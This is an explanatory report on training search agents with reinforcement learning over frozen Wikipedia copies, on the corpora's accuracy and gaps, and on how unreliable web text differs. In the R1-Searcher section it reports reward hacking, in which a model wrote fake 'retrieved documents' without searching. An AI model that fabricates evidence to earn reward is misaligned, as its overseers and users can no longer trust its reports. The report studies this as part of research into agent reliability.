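# Training search agents on Wikipedia and how far they come to trust retrieved text

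## How search agents are trained on a copy of Wikipedia

A search agent is a language model that answers questions using a search engine. It writes a query, reads the text that comes back, and then either writes another query or gives its answer. Since 2025 many research groups have trained such agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program attempts a task many times and the training makes its successful attempts more likely. Many of the openly published agents searched only a fixed copy of Wikipedia during training. People then use them to search the web, where pages can be promotional, biased, outdated or copied from one another. This mismatch raises the question of how far such agents come to trust the text they retrieve, and whether training on Wikipedia contributes to that trust.

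### From retrieval to search agents

On its own, a language model answers from parametric memory, which is what earlier training stored in its weights. That memory stops at some date, and a model that lacks a fact will often make up a plausible one. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the older remedy. A program uses the question to fetch a few passages from a collection of documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical RAG system as one that retrieves once and generates once. One search is often too few when the second half of a question depends on the answer to the first half, because the first query cannot include a name that has not been found yet. A search agent avoids this problem by choosing when to search, what to search for and when to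 stop.

The search engine in these experiments is usually a dense retriever, a separate and much smaller model that turns text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts about the same thing get vectors that are close together. Before training starts, the researchers run every passage in the collection through the retriever once and store the vectors. When the agent writes a query, the retriever turns it into a vector too and returns the passages with the nearest vectors.

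Reinforcement learning then trains the model on rollouts. A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, including all the searches and the final answer. A rule scores each rollout, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the text of high-scoring rollouts more probable and the text of low-scoring ones less probable. With an outcome reward, the score depends only on whether the final answer matches the reference answer.

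Training uses each rollout's advantage, which is how much better or worse it did than expected. In GRPO, a common algorithm in this field, the model attempts the same question several times. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose five attempts earn 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. If all five are right or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from its answers to that question. PPO, the older algorithm, trains an additional model to predict the reward and measures each rollout against the prediction.

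### One rollout of Search-R1

Later work most often copies the set-up from *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) calls the most widely adopted baseline among methods that reward only the outcome. Its training corpus, usually called Wiki-18, is the English Wikipedia of December 20, 2018, in a form that other researchers had prepared for an earlier retrieval system. According to *SimpleWikiSearch* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), the preparation removed tables, infoboxes, lists and disambiguation pages and cut the remaining text into separate 100-word blocks, which left 21,015,324 passages. The retriever, a model called E5, returns the three nearest passages for each query.

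The agent starts from a short prompt that tells it to reason whenever it gets new information, to search as many times as it wants if it lacks some knowledge, and to put its final answer between two markers. Jin and colleagues deliberately kept the instructions this bare to avoid steering the model toward any particular way of solving problems. As a result, the prompt contains no hint that a search result might be wrong.

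The worked example begins with the question "Curious is a women's fragrance by a singer born in what city and state?" The reference answer is "McComb, Mississippi". The agent writes down what it has to find out, then writes the query "Curious fragrance information". When the model produces the marker that closes the query, the program halts it, sends the query to the retriever and inserts the results into the text between two further markers. The retriever returns three passages in the standard setting, but the printed example shows only one for each search. The passage shown for this query is the start of the Wikipedia article on the perfume, and it names Britney Spears.

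With that passage in its context, the model writes that it now needs the birthplace of Britney Spears and searches for "Britney Spears birthplace". This returns a passage from the singer's article that gives McComb, Mississippi. The model then runs a third search, "McComb, Mississippi location", gets the opening of the article on the town, and answers "McComb, Mississippi". Search-R1 allows four actions, so the three searches and the answer use all of them. An output that contains neither a query nor an answer also counts as an action, and the program then inserts a sentence telling the model to think again.

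The exact-match reward is 1 if the answer and the reference are the same string after a simple normalisation (usually lower case, no punctuation, no articles), and 0 otherwise. "McComb, Mississippi" scores 1, while "McComb" or "McComb, a city in Mississippi" would score 0. For contrast, Jin and colleagues also print the attempt of a model trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine. It took the singer to be Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

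Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as self-verification, since the agent already had all the information it needed after the second. The check was narrow, because the agent looked up the town but still relied on a single passage from the second search for the claim that Spears comes from there. This worked on Wikipedia, and the rollout earned full reward.

### Why retrieved tokens do not count toward the loss

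A finished rollout is one long string of tokens, the word-pieces that language models read and write. The model wrote some of them and the retriever supplied the rest. The loss, the quantity that training minimises, ordinarily covers every token. If it covered the retrieved passages, training would push the model to produce the text of Wikipedia articles itself. Jin and colleagues therefore multiply each token's term in the loss by a mask that is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens the retriever supplied. They apply the same mask to the penalty that keeps the trained model from drifting too far from its starting point.

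They also compared training with and without the mask. Averaged over seven question sets, their 7-billion-parameter agent scored 0.431 in exact match with masking and 0.343 without it. The 3-billion version scored 0.303 and 0.262. Most of the later set-ups keep some version of the mask.

Masking stops training from teaching the model to recite retrieved passages, but the model still sees them in full, and every token it writes after a passage depends on that passage. The reward still applies to those later tokens, in which the agent may repeat a retrieved claim as fact, doubt it, search again, or answer. Anything training teaches the model about whether to believe a passage is learned through those tokens.

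### Questions, results and what they are worth

Jin and colleagues trained their agent on the combined training sets of Natural Questions and HotpotQA for 500 steps, using one machine with eight GPUs. Natural Questions contains questions that people typed into Google and that Wikipedia pages answer, while HotpotQA questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Over about the first 100 steps, the agent's responses became shorter as it dropped filler words. After that, it searched increasingly often and the reward rose.

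In the main result, from 2025, the trained 7-billion-parameter model averaged an exact match of 0.431 over seven question sets, about 41% higher than the 0.304 for plain RAG, which used the same retriever and corpus with an untrained model of the same family and size. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, which newer generations have since replaced, so the result is weak evidence of how well the best search agents do now. Part of the gain does not come from searching. Jin and colleagues also trained a version on the same questions with no search engine, and it reached 0.276, against 0.181 for the untrained model answering from memory. Exact match is strict about wording, so some of that difference may simply come from practice in giving short answers in the expected form. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the seven sets, the trained search agent scored only 0.196.

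The number of passages per search also mattered. The average fell to 0.375 with one passage and was 0.400 with five. Jin and colleagues suspect that one passage too often misses the needed fact, while five bring in irrelevant text, which may even discourage the model from using what it retrieves. They did not separately test whether irrelevant text has this discouraging effect. The idea assumes that an agent's reliance on retrieved text can change during training depending on how useful the text is.

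Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) closely reproduced this result in *EchoSpec*. They rebuilt the test environment, ran one of the released Search-R1 agents in it, and got an average exact match of 38.7 out of 100. Jin and colleagues had reported 38.5 for the version that started from an instruction-tuned model.

### R1-Searcher

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use a similar design in *R1-Searcher*, but with a different copy of Wikipedia and a different way of rewarding the agent. Their corpus comes from KILT, a group of knowledge tasks that share one Wikipedia snapshot from August 2019. They count 29 million passages of 100 words, each with its article's title attached. Xiong and Zhang report that splitting the same snapshot by the rules used for Wiki-18 gives 22,220,793 passages, so the two counts presumably reflect different cleaning and splitting. The retriever is BGE-large-en-v1.5, another dense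 model.

A fixed corpus cannot answer every question, so Song and colleagues first sorted questions by difficulty. They had an untrained model with access to the local retriever attempt questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA (another set of questions that combine several Wikipedia articles) and counted how many attempts it needed to get each one right. They labelled a question "medium" if it took ten to twenty attempts and "difficult" if it took more than twenty. They left the easy questions, which took fewer than ten, out of training.

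The training has two stages. The first uses 350 questions of medium difficulty and gives the agent 0.5 for making at least one search, whatever its answer, and another 0.5 for following the required output format. Song and colleagues found this stage necessary for one of their two starting models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which otherwise answered from memory without searching. The second stage uses 8,148 questions. It drops the reward for searching, subtracts 2 for a broken format, and rewards the answer by its word overlap with the reference. This overlap is measured by the F1 score, 2 × IN / (PN + RN), where PN is the number of words in the agent's answer, RN the number in the reference, and IN the number they share. For example, "McComb" would earn 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or about 0.67, if the reference were "McComb, Mississippi", while an exact-match reward would give it 0. In their comparison,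 training with the F1 reward led to an average of 60.6 on a looser accuracy measure (whether the answer contains the reference), compared with 39.7 for an exact-match reward.

R1-Searcher masks the retrieved text as Search-R1 does. Its format check also forbids the model from making up search results. Song and colleagues added this rule because in some runs the model wrote its own "retrieved documents", complete with the markers that should surround search results, without sending any query. They count this as reward hacking, meaning that a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend.

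| | Search-R1 | R1-Searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia copy | December 2018 | August 2019 (KILT) |
| Passages of 100 words | 21 million | 29 million |
| Retriever | E5 | BGE-large-en-v1.5 |
| Limit per question | 4 actions | 8 searches |
| Source of training questions | Natural Questions, HotpotQA | HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA |
| Reward | exact match | searching and format, then word overlap and format |

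Neither agent encountered a web page during training, although Song and colleagues tested theirs on live Google results afterward.

### Why researchers freeze the corpus

Song and colleagues give training speed and cost as their reasons for using a local copy of Wikipedia, and other groups have since published figures for both. *OffSeeker* (2026) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model on live search for 50 steps cost about $350 in search fees, with each step taking 20 to 30 minutes. At that rate, the 500 steps of Search-R1 would cost some $3,500 and take a week or more, though the two runs differ in batch size and in other ways. *SearchGym* (2026) puts the fees for ASearcher, a method that searches the web during training, at over $500 a run. The agents in *LiteResearcher* (2026) made 73.2 million tool calls over their full training, 45.8 million searches and 27.4 million page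 visits, which the paper estimates would cost $59,000 to $243,000 from commercial services. All three papers promote offline training, and high estimates for web search help their case, but even the low figures are a problem for a university group that wants to run dozens of experiments.

*ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) compares two training runs of the same model, an agent that handles images as well as text. Each run made one pass over the data, one using a local Wikipedia corpus and the other live Google search. The local run was 13.1 times as fast (457 seconds against 6,018) and incurred no fees, and the agent trained online was only 1.88% more accurate on average over five benchmarks. The paper concludes that the locally trained agent learned a general search skill. That may be so, but benchmark accuracy does not measure how either agent would treat a page with a false claim on it.

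The remaining reason is repeatability. Web pages change, move and disappear, so two groups that train or test on the live web in different months are not doing the same experiment. *UniACE* (2026) reports that when researchers froze a copy of the pages behind BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-search questions, a substantial share of the questions could no longer be solved because links had died or pages had changed. A fixed corpus returns the same passages for the same query every time. Without one, Yang and colleagues could hardly have come within 0.2 points of someone else's published score.

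These reasons apply equally to a frozen copy of part of the web. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) trains its agent on a snapshot of ClueWeb22, a large research collection of web pages, and uses live search only for testing. Researchers seem to have chosen Wikipedia for convenience. The standard question sets come from Wikipedia articles and have short answers that a program can check, and the 2018 copy was already split into passages and in common use. Zhao and colleagues observe that benchmarks for web agents standardise only the test questions and supply no shared training environment, so researchers fall back on multi-hop questions (which require several linked facts) with local retrieval.

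### How common the set-up still is in 2026

Papers from 2026 show that training search agents on a fixed copy of Wikipedia is well established. Zhao and colleagues describe Wiki-18 as widely used and trained agents on it with four different algorithms, but they also found gaps serious enough that they built a repaired version. Yang and colleagues describe the usual recipe as training on multi-hop questions over a fixed Wikipedia index with an outcome reward, typically exact match. They follow the Search-R1 protocol, which uses 21 million passages, the E5 retriever, three passages per query and at most four searches. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which is about agents that should decline to answer when they do not know, uses a search environment it describes as identical to Search-R1's, except that each query returns five passages.

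*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also uses the 2019 copy, the KILT snapshot, again split into more than 29 million passages of 100 words. It trains a newer model, Qwen3-4B, on 14,000 questions. E5 retrieves three passages per query, and the baseline uses an F1 reward.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, also teaches the recipe. It introduces agents through the Search-R1 task and uses the published 3-billion-parameter agent's score as the one to beat. Researchers who depart from the recipe often still use Wikipedia. The agent in *MARS* (2026) searches Wikipedia in several languages with text-search commands instead of a dense retriever. Xiong and Zhang object to the old 100-word blocks and offer a new offline environment with longer passages that preserve section structure, built from the English Wikipedia of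 June 2026.

A handful of papers can't establish how common Wikipedia-only training is, and there are alternatives, such as the ClueWeb22 agent. Still, there is a good chance that an openly published search agent from this line of research has practised searching only Wikipedia.

### Default trust and calibrated trust

This training might affect both an agent's default trust and how well its trust is calibrated. Default trust is how readily an agent adopts a claim from a retrieved passage when nothing marks the passage as good or bad. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how likely a passage of that kind is to be right.

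Suppose a woman has always lived in a town where every bus stop timetable is correct. Her default trust in timetables is high, and it serves her well there. She then moves to a city where the bus company has replaced the timetables at only half the stops and left outdated ones at the rest. She will miss buses if she keeps believing every timetable, and waste time at the stops with correct ones if she decides they are all worthless. With calibrated trust, she relies on timetables that carry this year's date and checks the faded ones against her phone.

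Lowering an agent's trust in everything therefore can't replace calibration. An agent that doubted everything would discard good pages along with bad ones and do worse on Wikipedia than an agent that believed everything. The example also shows why the problem can stay hidden. In the first town, a woman with calibrated trust and a woman who believes whatever is posted at a bus stop catch the same buses, so nobody could tell them apart. Likewise, an agent with either kind of trust can score high on a clean corpus.

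A search agent over-trusts text when it accepts claims more readily than the reliability of that kind of page justifies. Discussions of over-trust tend to treat three separate claims as one, though each needs its own evidence. One is that trained search agents over-trust unreliable text. Researchers can test this by showing a trained agent false passages and counting how often it abandons a correct answer.

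Showing that search training caused the over-trust also requires testing the base model, the model as it was before search training, on the same false passages. Language models read retrieved text long before anyone trains them to search, so a model may have been just as credulous at the start.

The most specific claim is that the clean corpus causes the failures. Yang and colleagues attribute the failures they measure to the combination of clean question-answering corpora, in which repetition and evidence always go together, and exact-match scoring, which rewards the agent for stopping at the first passage that states an answer. Comparing the trained agent with its base model cannot separate the effects of these two causes, or of the prompt, retriever and questions used in training, because the agent was exposed to all of them at once. To test the clean corpus alone, researchers need two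 agents with the same base model, questions, retriever and reward, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on a collection that includes unreliable pages.

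## How accurate, consistent and complete the Wikipedia copies are

The claim that a clean corpus makes search agents too trusting assumes that the Wikipedia copies are clean. Most of the evidence on this comes from studies of versions older or newer than the 2018 and 2019 copies, so it applies to them only roughly. It also covers several properties, and a copy can have one without another. For example, a passage can be accurate when written but wrong a few years later, and a corpus can contain no false statements but lack the article that a question needs.

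### Errors of fact

The best-known comparison dates from 2005, when Nature asked experts to look for mistakes in articles on 42 scientific topics from Wikipedia and the Encyclopaedia Britannica. They counted 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, which *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) gives as 3.85 and 2.92 per entry. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors, such as misunderstanding an important concept. Britannica called the study fatally flawed, partly because some reviewers had seen only excerpts of its articles, but Nature stood by its result. According to *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), an overview of research on Wikipedia, later repeats with larger samples suggest that Wikipedia came to surpass general encyclopedias like Britannica.

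These counts are per article, but an agent needs to know the chance that a single retrieved statement is false. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) studied single statements, though they measured support rather than truth. They had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, split the sentences of 1,485 articles about people into separate claims and look for evidence for each one. About 19% of the claims in the opening sections had no support in the rest of the article. Of the main-text claims that cited a publicly accessible source, about 27% had no support in that source.

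Those figures are less bad than they sound, because many articles rely on books and paywalled papers, which the study could not check and which Walden and colleagues regard as legitimate sources. Human annotators also agreed with one another only moderately about what counts as support, so the labels are noisy. However, opening sections often give a person's dates and places of birth and death that appear nowhere else in the article. Multi-hop questions often ask for these facts, and a search agent that tried to check a birthplace against the rest of the article might find nothing to compare it with.

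Some errors also stay on Wikipedia after evidence against them appears. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) found that 32.9% of the problematic citations to retracted papers were still uncorrected when the researchers collected their data. Editors fix many other errors quickly, especially vandalism, but a frozen copy keeps whatever was on each page the day it was made and gets none of the later repairs.

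### Contradictions between articles

If two articles contradict each other, at least one is normally wrong, and researchers can look for such conflicts without first establishing the truth. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) estimates how common they are in the English Wikipedia of November 2024. The researchers ran 700 randomly chosen individual facts through CLAIRE, a program in which a language model searches the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicting evidence. CLAIRE flagged 44 facts, and human reviewers confirmed 23 of them.

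In the sample, 3.3% of the facts conflicted with another article, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. Semnani and colleagues treat this figure as a lower bound because the program can miss conflicts. It isn't an error rate, because the sampled fact may be the correct side of the disagreement, and an error that no other article contradicts would not be counted.

Many of the conflicts are small. The same researchers compiled a separate set of 331 contradicted facts from articles that Wikipedia's editors treat as especially important. Of these, 54.7% involved numbers, and in 23.0% the two figures differed by one unit, often a year. In one numerical conflict, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave his colleague Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gives his birth date as February 1902, which makes him 34. Semnani and colleagues report more conflicts in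 history and social topics than in mathematics and technology. Their figure for history, 17.7%, includes unconfirmed flags and is hard to reconcile with 44 flags in 700 facts overall, so the ranking is more useful than the percentages.

An agent in training would rarely run into these conflicts. Semnani and colleagues applied the same method to AmbigQA, a question set built from Natural Questions, and found that 4.0% of its examples (±1.1 points) had an answer that something else in the same copy of Wikipedia contradicts. The agent would see the contradicting passage only if the retriever ranked it among the top few out of millions. The 2018 copy may be more consistent still, because its makers removed the tables. An agent using it could not see one of the study's conflicts, in which a table dates the creation of a French duchy 23 years earlier than the article on its first holder does.

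### Neutral wording and uneven coverage

Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires articles to present the significant published views fairly and in proportion, without taking a side. Its verifiability policy requires that readers be able to trace claims to reliable published sources. Volunteers enforce both by deleting claims they can't verify and reversing edits that argue for one side. Even so, Harvard Business School researchers found in 2012 and 2014 that Wikipedia's articles were more biased than Britannica's, mostly, they concluded, because Wikipedia's were longer. *The Most Important Laboratory* cites a finding that articles on contentious topics tend to improve when their editors are more polarised.

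Bias in what Wikipedia covers is easier to establish than bias in its wording. The regular editors of the English edition skew male and white, and researchers have documented gaps in its coverage of women and the Global South. When a search agent runs into one of these gaps, its search finds nothing useful, whereas biased wording would give it a slanted page to read. The training questions probably avoid most disputes because they need short answers that a program can check, such as a name or a year.

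Wikipedia's uniform style matters more for trust. Reliable and unreliable statements mostly appear in the same measured prose, so an agent can learn little from a passage's wording about whether to believe it. Dubious web pages are more likely to contain warning signs, such as a sales pitch, but an agent that has read only encyclopedia articles during search training has had no reason to learn what those signs mean.

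### What a 2018 copy gets wrong today

A copy from December 2018 describes Elizabeth II as the reigning British monarch and the United Kingdom as a member of the European Union, and it has no article on COVID-19. It also lacks many newer articles. The 2019 snapshot behind R1-Searcher's corpus has 5.9 million articles, while Xiong and Zhang indexed 7,189,602 from June 2026, about 1.3 million more, though the two counts may follow slightly different rules.

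The questions, like the text, have become outdated. *SearchGym*, which promotes its own synthetic training environment, includes an audit of the Natural Questions and HotpotQA items that Search-R1 trained on. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged each question and its reference answer and flagged 20.64% of the pairs as defective.

| Defect | Share of training questions |
|---|---|
| Answer changes over time | 12.75% |
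| Unclear question | 4.71% |
| Factually wrong answer | 2.82% |
| Mixed languages | 0.36% |

One of the time-sensitive questions asks how many times the University of Georgia has won the Southeastern Conference, an American college sports league. The reference answer is 13, but the audit gives the current figure as 16. For India's rank among the world's economies, the reference answer is seventh and the audit's is fourth. *SearchGym* argues that such questions corrupt the reward, because they penalise an agent for a correct answer and leave it to guess which year the question refers to.

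Text that a user in 2026 would find outdated rarely hurts an agent that relies on the corpus during training, because the passages come from about the same time as the answer key. It is a problem for an agent that answers from newer knowledge in its own memory. If a 2018 article credits Georgia with 13 titles, the agent that copies the number earns full reward and the one that remembers later seasons earns nothing. Agents also get little practice in checking how old a passage is, because the whole collection dates from a single day.

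### Missing documents

The 2018 copy's most consequential defect for training is that it lacks many of the documents the questions depend on. Zhao and colleagues checked it against three multi-hop question sets, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, which list the Wikipedia documents that support each answer. They found that 295,331 of those documents were missing. Of the 9,000 questions in their own training set, which they drew from the same three sources, 3,321 (37%) depended on at least one missing document, so the agent could not find complete evidence for them.

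Zhao and colleagues checked the training records of their Search-R1 agent and found that about a quarter of the 3,321 questions had affected training. In theory these questions should do little harm, since a question that the agent gets wrong every time has no effect. But the agent had answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once. It got all eight attempts right on 831 of those, which has no effect either. It had a mixture of right and wrong attempts on the other 866, which made up almost 10% of the whole training set.

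Zhao and colleagues believe that most of these successes came from parametric memory. That is the most likely explanation, but they didn't test it. Some questions ask the agent to compare two things, and a guess between two options is right half the time. The missing fact may also appear in an article that the question writers didn't list. In all these cases, the agent earned reward for an answer it could not have gotten from the listed evidence.

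They then added the missing documents to the 2018 copy and trained agents on both versions. To see whether the effect depended on the training algorithm, they used four, all starting from Qwen3-8B. Search-R1's method gives every part of a rollout the same credit for the final answer. The other three (GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO) estimate in different ways which searches helped. The table shows average exact match over five question sets when each agent searched the completed copy during the test.

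| Algorithm | Trained on the 2018 copy | Trained on the completed copy | Gap | Size of gap without the unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.69 | 49.49 | 5.80 | 0.28 |
| GiGPO | 44.11 | 47.23 | 3.12 | 0.22 |
| IGPO | 43.70 | 49.12 | 5.42 | 1.03 |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.57 | 44.63 | 2.06 | 0.89 |

Training on the completed copy raised scores by about 2 to 6 points. For the control in the last column, Zhao and colleagues removed every question with a missing document from the training set and retrained all the agents on each version of the corpus. The gap shrank to about one point at most and didn't consistently favour either version. This is good evidence that the unanswerable questions caused the loss, and that the extra articles made little difference by themselves.

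The gain from training on the completed copy also depends on what the agent can search during the test. When the agents searched the original 2018 copy, having trained on the completed one raised scores by 3.7 points for Search-R1, 4.1 for IGPO and 0.9 for GiGPO, and lowered Tree-GRPO's by 0.2. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the corpus matters more than the choice of algorithm. That is a little strong, because the best and worst algorithms are 4.9 points apart on the completed copy, more than GiGPO or Tree-GRPO gained from the repair. However, the four perform almost identically after training on the 2018 copy, so published comparisons on that copy may be of little use for judging which algorithm is better.

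The 37% is not a figure for the published Search-R1 agent, because that agent trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the check for missing documents did not include Natural Questions. Missing documents probably affect Search-R1's successors more if they train on 2WikiMultiHopQA with the 2018 copy. Zhao and colleagues trained a Search-R1 agent on the completed copy and tested it with both copies. On 2WikiMultiHopQA it scored 70.55 with the completed copy and 45.95 with the 2018 copy. On HotpotQA it scored 57.92 and 50.77.

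When a document is missing from the Wikipedia copy, the agent's search may return passages that are true but lack the information it needs, so it has to search further or fall back on memory. The agent may learn from this that a search can fail. It doesn't encounter passages that state a wrong answer as fact, which is the situation that matters for over-trust.

### Why the answer key agrees with the corpus

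How far a search agent comes to trust retrieved text depends less on Wikipedia's overall accuracy than on where the reference answers came from. People wrote most of those answers by reading Wikipedia, which is also what the agent searches. When the agent finds a passage that answers the question, the passage is therefore almost guaranteed to match the reference answer, whether or not they are right.

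If the reference answers used in training come from the same Wikipedia copy that the agent searches, the agent earns full reward for repeating the copy's mistakes. An agent that notices a mistake and gives the true answer loses the reward, and one that never questions the text does as well as any other.

How closely the Wikipedia copy agrees with the reference answers depends on how each question set was made. For Natural Questions, the agreement is close to literal, because annotators marked the answer to each Google user's question on a Wikipedia page they were given, so the reference answer is a piece of Wikipedia text. The two can still differ, since the 2018 copy may have a later revision of the page than the one the annotator saw.

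For HotpotQA, crowdworkers read passages from Wikipedia, usually from two linked articles, and wrote a question that needed both, along with the answer and the sentences that support it. Some answers are "yes" or "no", or a choice between two things, so they may not appear as answers in any passage, but the facts behind them still come from Wikipedia. The crowdworkers used an older copy of Wikipedia than the 2018 one, and the 7-point drop in the test above suggests that the later copy lacks usable versions of some articles they relied on.

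For 2WikiMultiHopQA the link is less direct. Its creators generated many of the questions from templates, using facts from Wikidata (a database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia), and paired them with Wikipedia passages that contain the evidence. A Wikidata entry and an article can disagree after either one changes. The 2018 copy also causes the most failures on this dataset, as the 25-point drop shows, mostly because the needed passage is missing. When Zhao and colleagues repaired the corpus, they added the documents that the question writers had listed as evidence, so the corpus matched the answer key more closely.

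Even when the documents are present, the copy sometimes contradicts itself or the reference answer is wrong. In the AmbigQA measurement, about 4% of the answers had a contradicting statement elsewhere in the same copy. Semnani and colleagues studied FEVEROUS, a set of claims that people had checked against Wikipedia and labelled as supported or refuted, and found that 7.3% of the claims could have received the opposite label if the annotator had used a different article. The *SearchGym* audit found a reference answer that names the monkey in *The Lion King* as Kwaheri instead of Rafiki, so an agent that believes a correct passage on that question gets no reward. Such cases are a few per cent of the total, and they do little to teach an agent to tell good passages from bad ones, because it can be penalised as readily for believing either.

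Training on Wikipedia does penalize an agent for relying on an accurate passage about the wrong subject. Semnani and colleagues give the example of Jonathan Browning, a name shared by an American gunsmith born in 1805, a British car executive born in 1959, and the gunsmith's son, born in 1859 according to the article on his more famous half-brother. An agent asked for the son's year of birth will answer 1805 and receive no reward if it accepts the first Jonathan Browning it finds. Training on Wikipedia can therefore teach an agent to check that a passage is about the right person, but it gives the agent very little practice in checking whether the passage is true.

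## How web search results differ from Wikipedia

Outside training, a search agent usually queries a commercial search engine such as Google or Bing, where it also has to judge whether a passage is true. How often that matters depends on what the search engine returns, and researchers have measured some properties of web pages much better than others.

### Sites with something to sell

Wikipedia carries no advertising, and its editors delete articles that promote a product. Most other websites have a commercial purpose. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) checked whether sites had a clear financial incentive to attract visitors. The study looked for advertisements and affiliate links (which earn a site money when its readers buy something elsewhere) and used a language model to categorise each site from a few of its pages. In a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 59.9%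 of ordinary sites had such an incentive, as did 79.6% of sites whose prose came mostly from language models.

A page can be accurate even if its publisher has a financial incentive. A plumber's website is probably right about the plumber's phone number but less reliable on whether a homeowner needs a new boiler.

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESEARCH*, looked for content farms in Google results. Content farms are sites that publish many shallow articles full of search terms to rank high. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write a query for each of 1,000 imaginary users, based on a short description of the user, and collected up to ten top results per query, which gave them 8,933 websites. GPT-4.1 then flagged 380 of the sites (4.3%) as probable content farms, mainly for shallow content, heavy advertising or a lack of credible sources.

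Dong and colleagues call content farms prevalent, but they found 380 across 1,000 queries, so most searches turned up none. A language model both wrote the queries and judged the sites, a method the paper calls tentative. However, the count leaves out other kinds of unreliable site, such as shops that exaggerate what their products do and blogs whose writers are sincere but mistaken.

### Machine-written text

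Several groups have measured how much of the web comes from language models. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and used two detectors, which are programs that estimate whether a language model produced a text. Detectors sometimes flag human writing and miss AI writing, so the researchers tested both on texts of known origin and on pages from before 2022, when almost every flag must have been a false alarm, and corrected their totals for the errors. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran one of the same detectors on English pages from Common Crawl and reported the share it flagged.

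The other two groups started from search results. He and Govindan searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 how-to articles and classified each site in the results based on 15 of its pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and ran a detector on the pages these services cited.

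| Study | Sample | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with a date after ChatGPT's release | over a third |
| He and Govindan | Sites in Bing's results for how-to searches, 2025 | 13.6% |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Pages that four AI search services cited | about 16% |

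The gap between 24% and 10% probably comes mostly from differences in method, since both groups used the same archive and shared a detector. Visokay and colleagues corrected for detector errors and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters. They also included other languages, but that can't explain the higher figure, because they found more machine-written text in English than elsewhere.

The two figures from search results are probably too low. The system He and Govindan used recognised none of the 67 test sites they made in September 2026 with a commercial website builder, because its detector misses text from newer models. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested their detector on 105 articles from news sites that journalists had identified as machine-written, and it missed about 31%.

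Bing did little to filter these sites out. For 43.8% of the how-to queries, at least one of the top ten results led to a site with mostly machine-written text, and for 63.5% at least one of the top twenty did. The median rank of such sites was 12, compared with 11 for the others. Among the AI search services, Copilot drew 27.8% of its cited pages from machine-written sources, Gemini 14.7%, Perplexity 9.4% and ChatGPT 7.3%, so an agent's exposure to machine-written text depends a good deal on which search service it uses.

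Machine-written text is not necessarily false, and none of these studies checked whether the pages were accurate. Machine-written text still matters for trust because a language model can write careless and careful claims in equally smooth prose. If an agent learned to distrust clumsy or pushy writing, that habit would help it less as language models write more of the web.

### The same claim on many sites

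When two web pages agree, one may have copied the other, or both may come from one owner. He and Govindan found groups of sites with a shared owner by looking for advertising accounts that appeared on more than one site. Among sites with mostly machine-written text, 17.3% of those with an advertising account shared it with another site, compared with 8.8% for ordinary sites. The largest group had 18 sites about recipes, homes and similar subjects, with over 290,000 posts in total. Each site credited all its articles to one invented author with a computer-generated portrait. Common ownership doesn't prove that these sites repeat one another's claims, and He and Govindan did not compare the claims.

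Researchers have measured copying more directly for Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025 and writes with its chatbot, Grok. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) compared 883,858 of its articles with Wikipedia's and found that 56% carried a notice that the content was adapted from Wikipedia. Some articles without the notice were copies too. One, on an Indian power station, repeats Wikipedia's opening, including the faulty phrase "Commissioned on 1996".

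An agent that finds the year 1996 on both Wikipedia and Grokipedia has only one piece of evidence, because the Grokipedia passage is a copy or paraphrase of Wikipedia's. Following Grokipedia's citations would rarely reveal the copying. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted only 445 citations to Wikipedia and its sister sites in all of Grokipedia, about one in every 100,000.

### Partisanship, age and contradiction

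NewsGuard, which sells reliability labels for news sites and so has a stake in the subject, put election questions to seven chatbots in 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. The audit covered only election questions, so it doesn't measure how often partisan pages appear in other searches. Wikipedia's neutrality policy is meant to keep out partisan articles, so an agent trained there would hardly have seen any.

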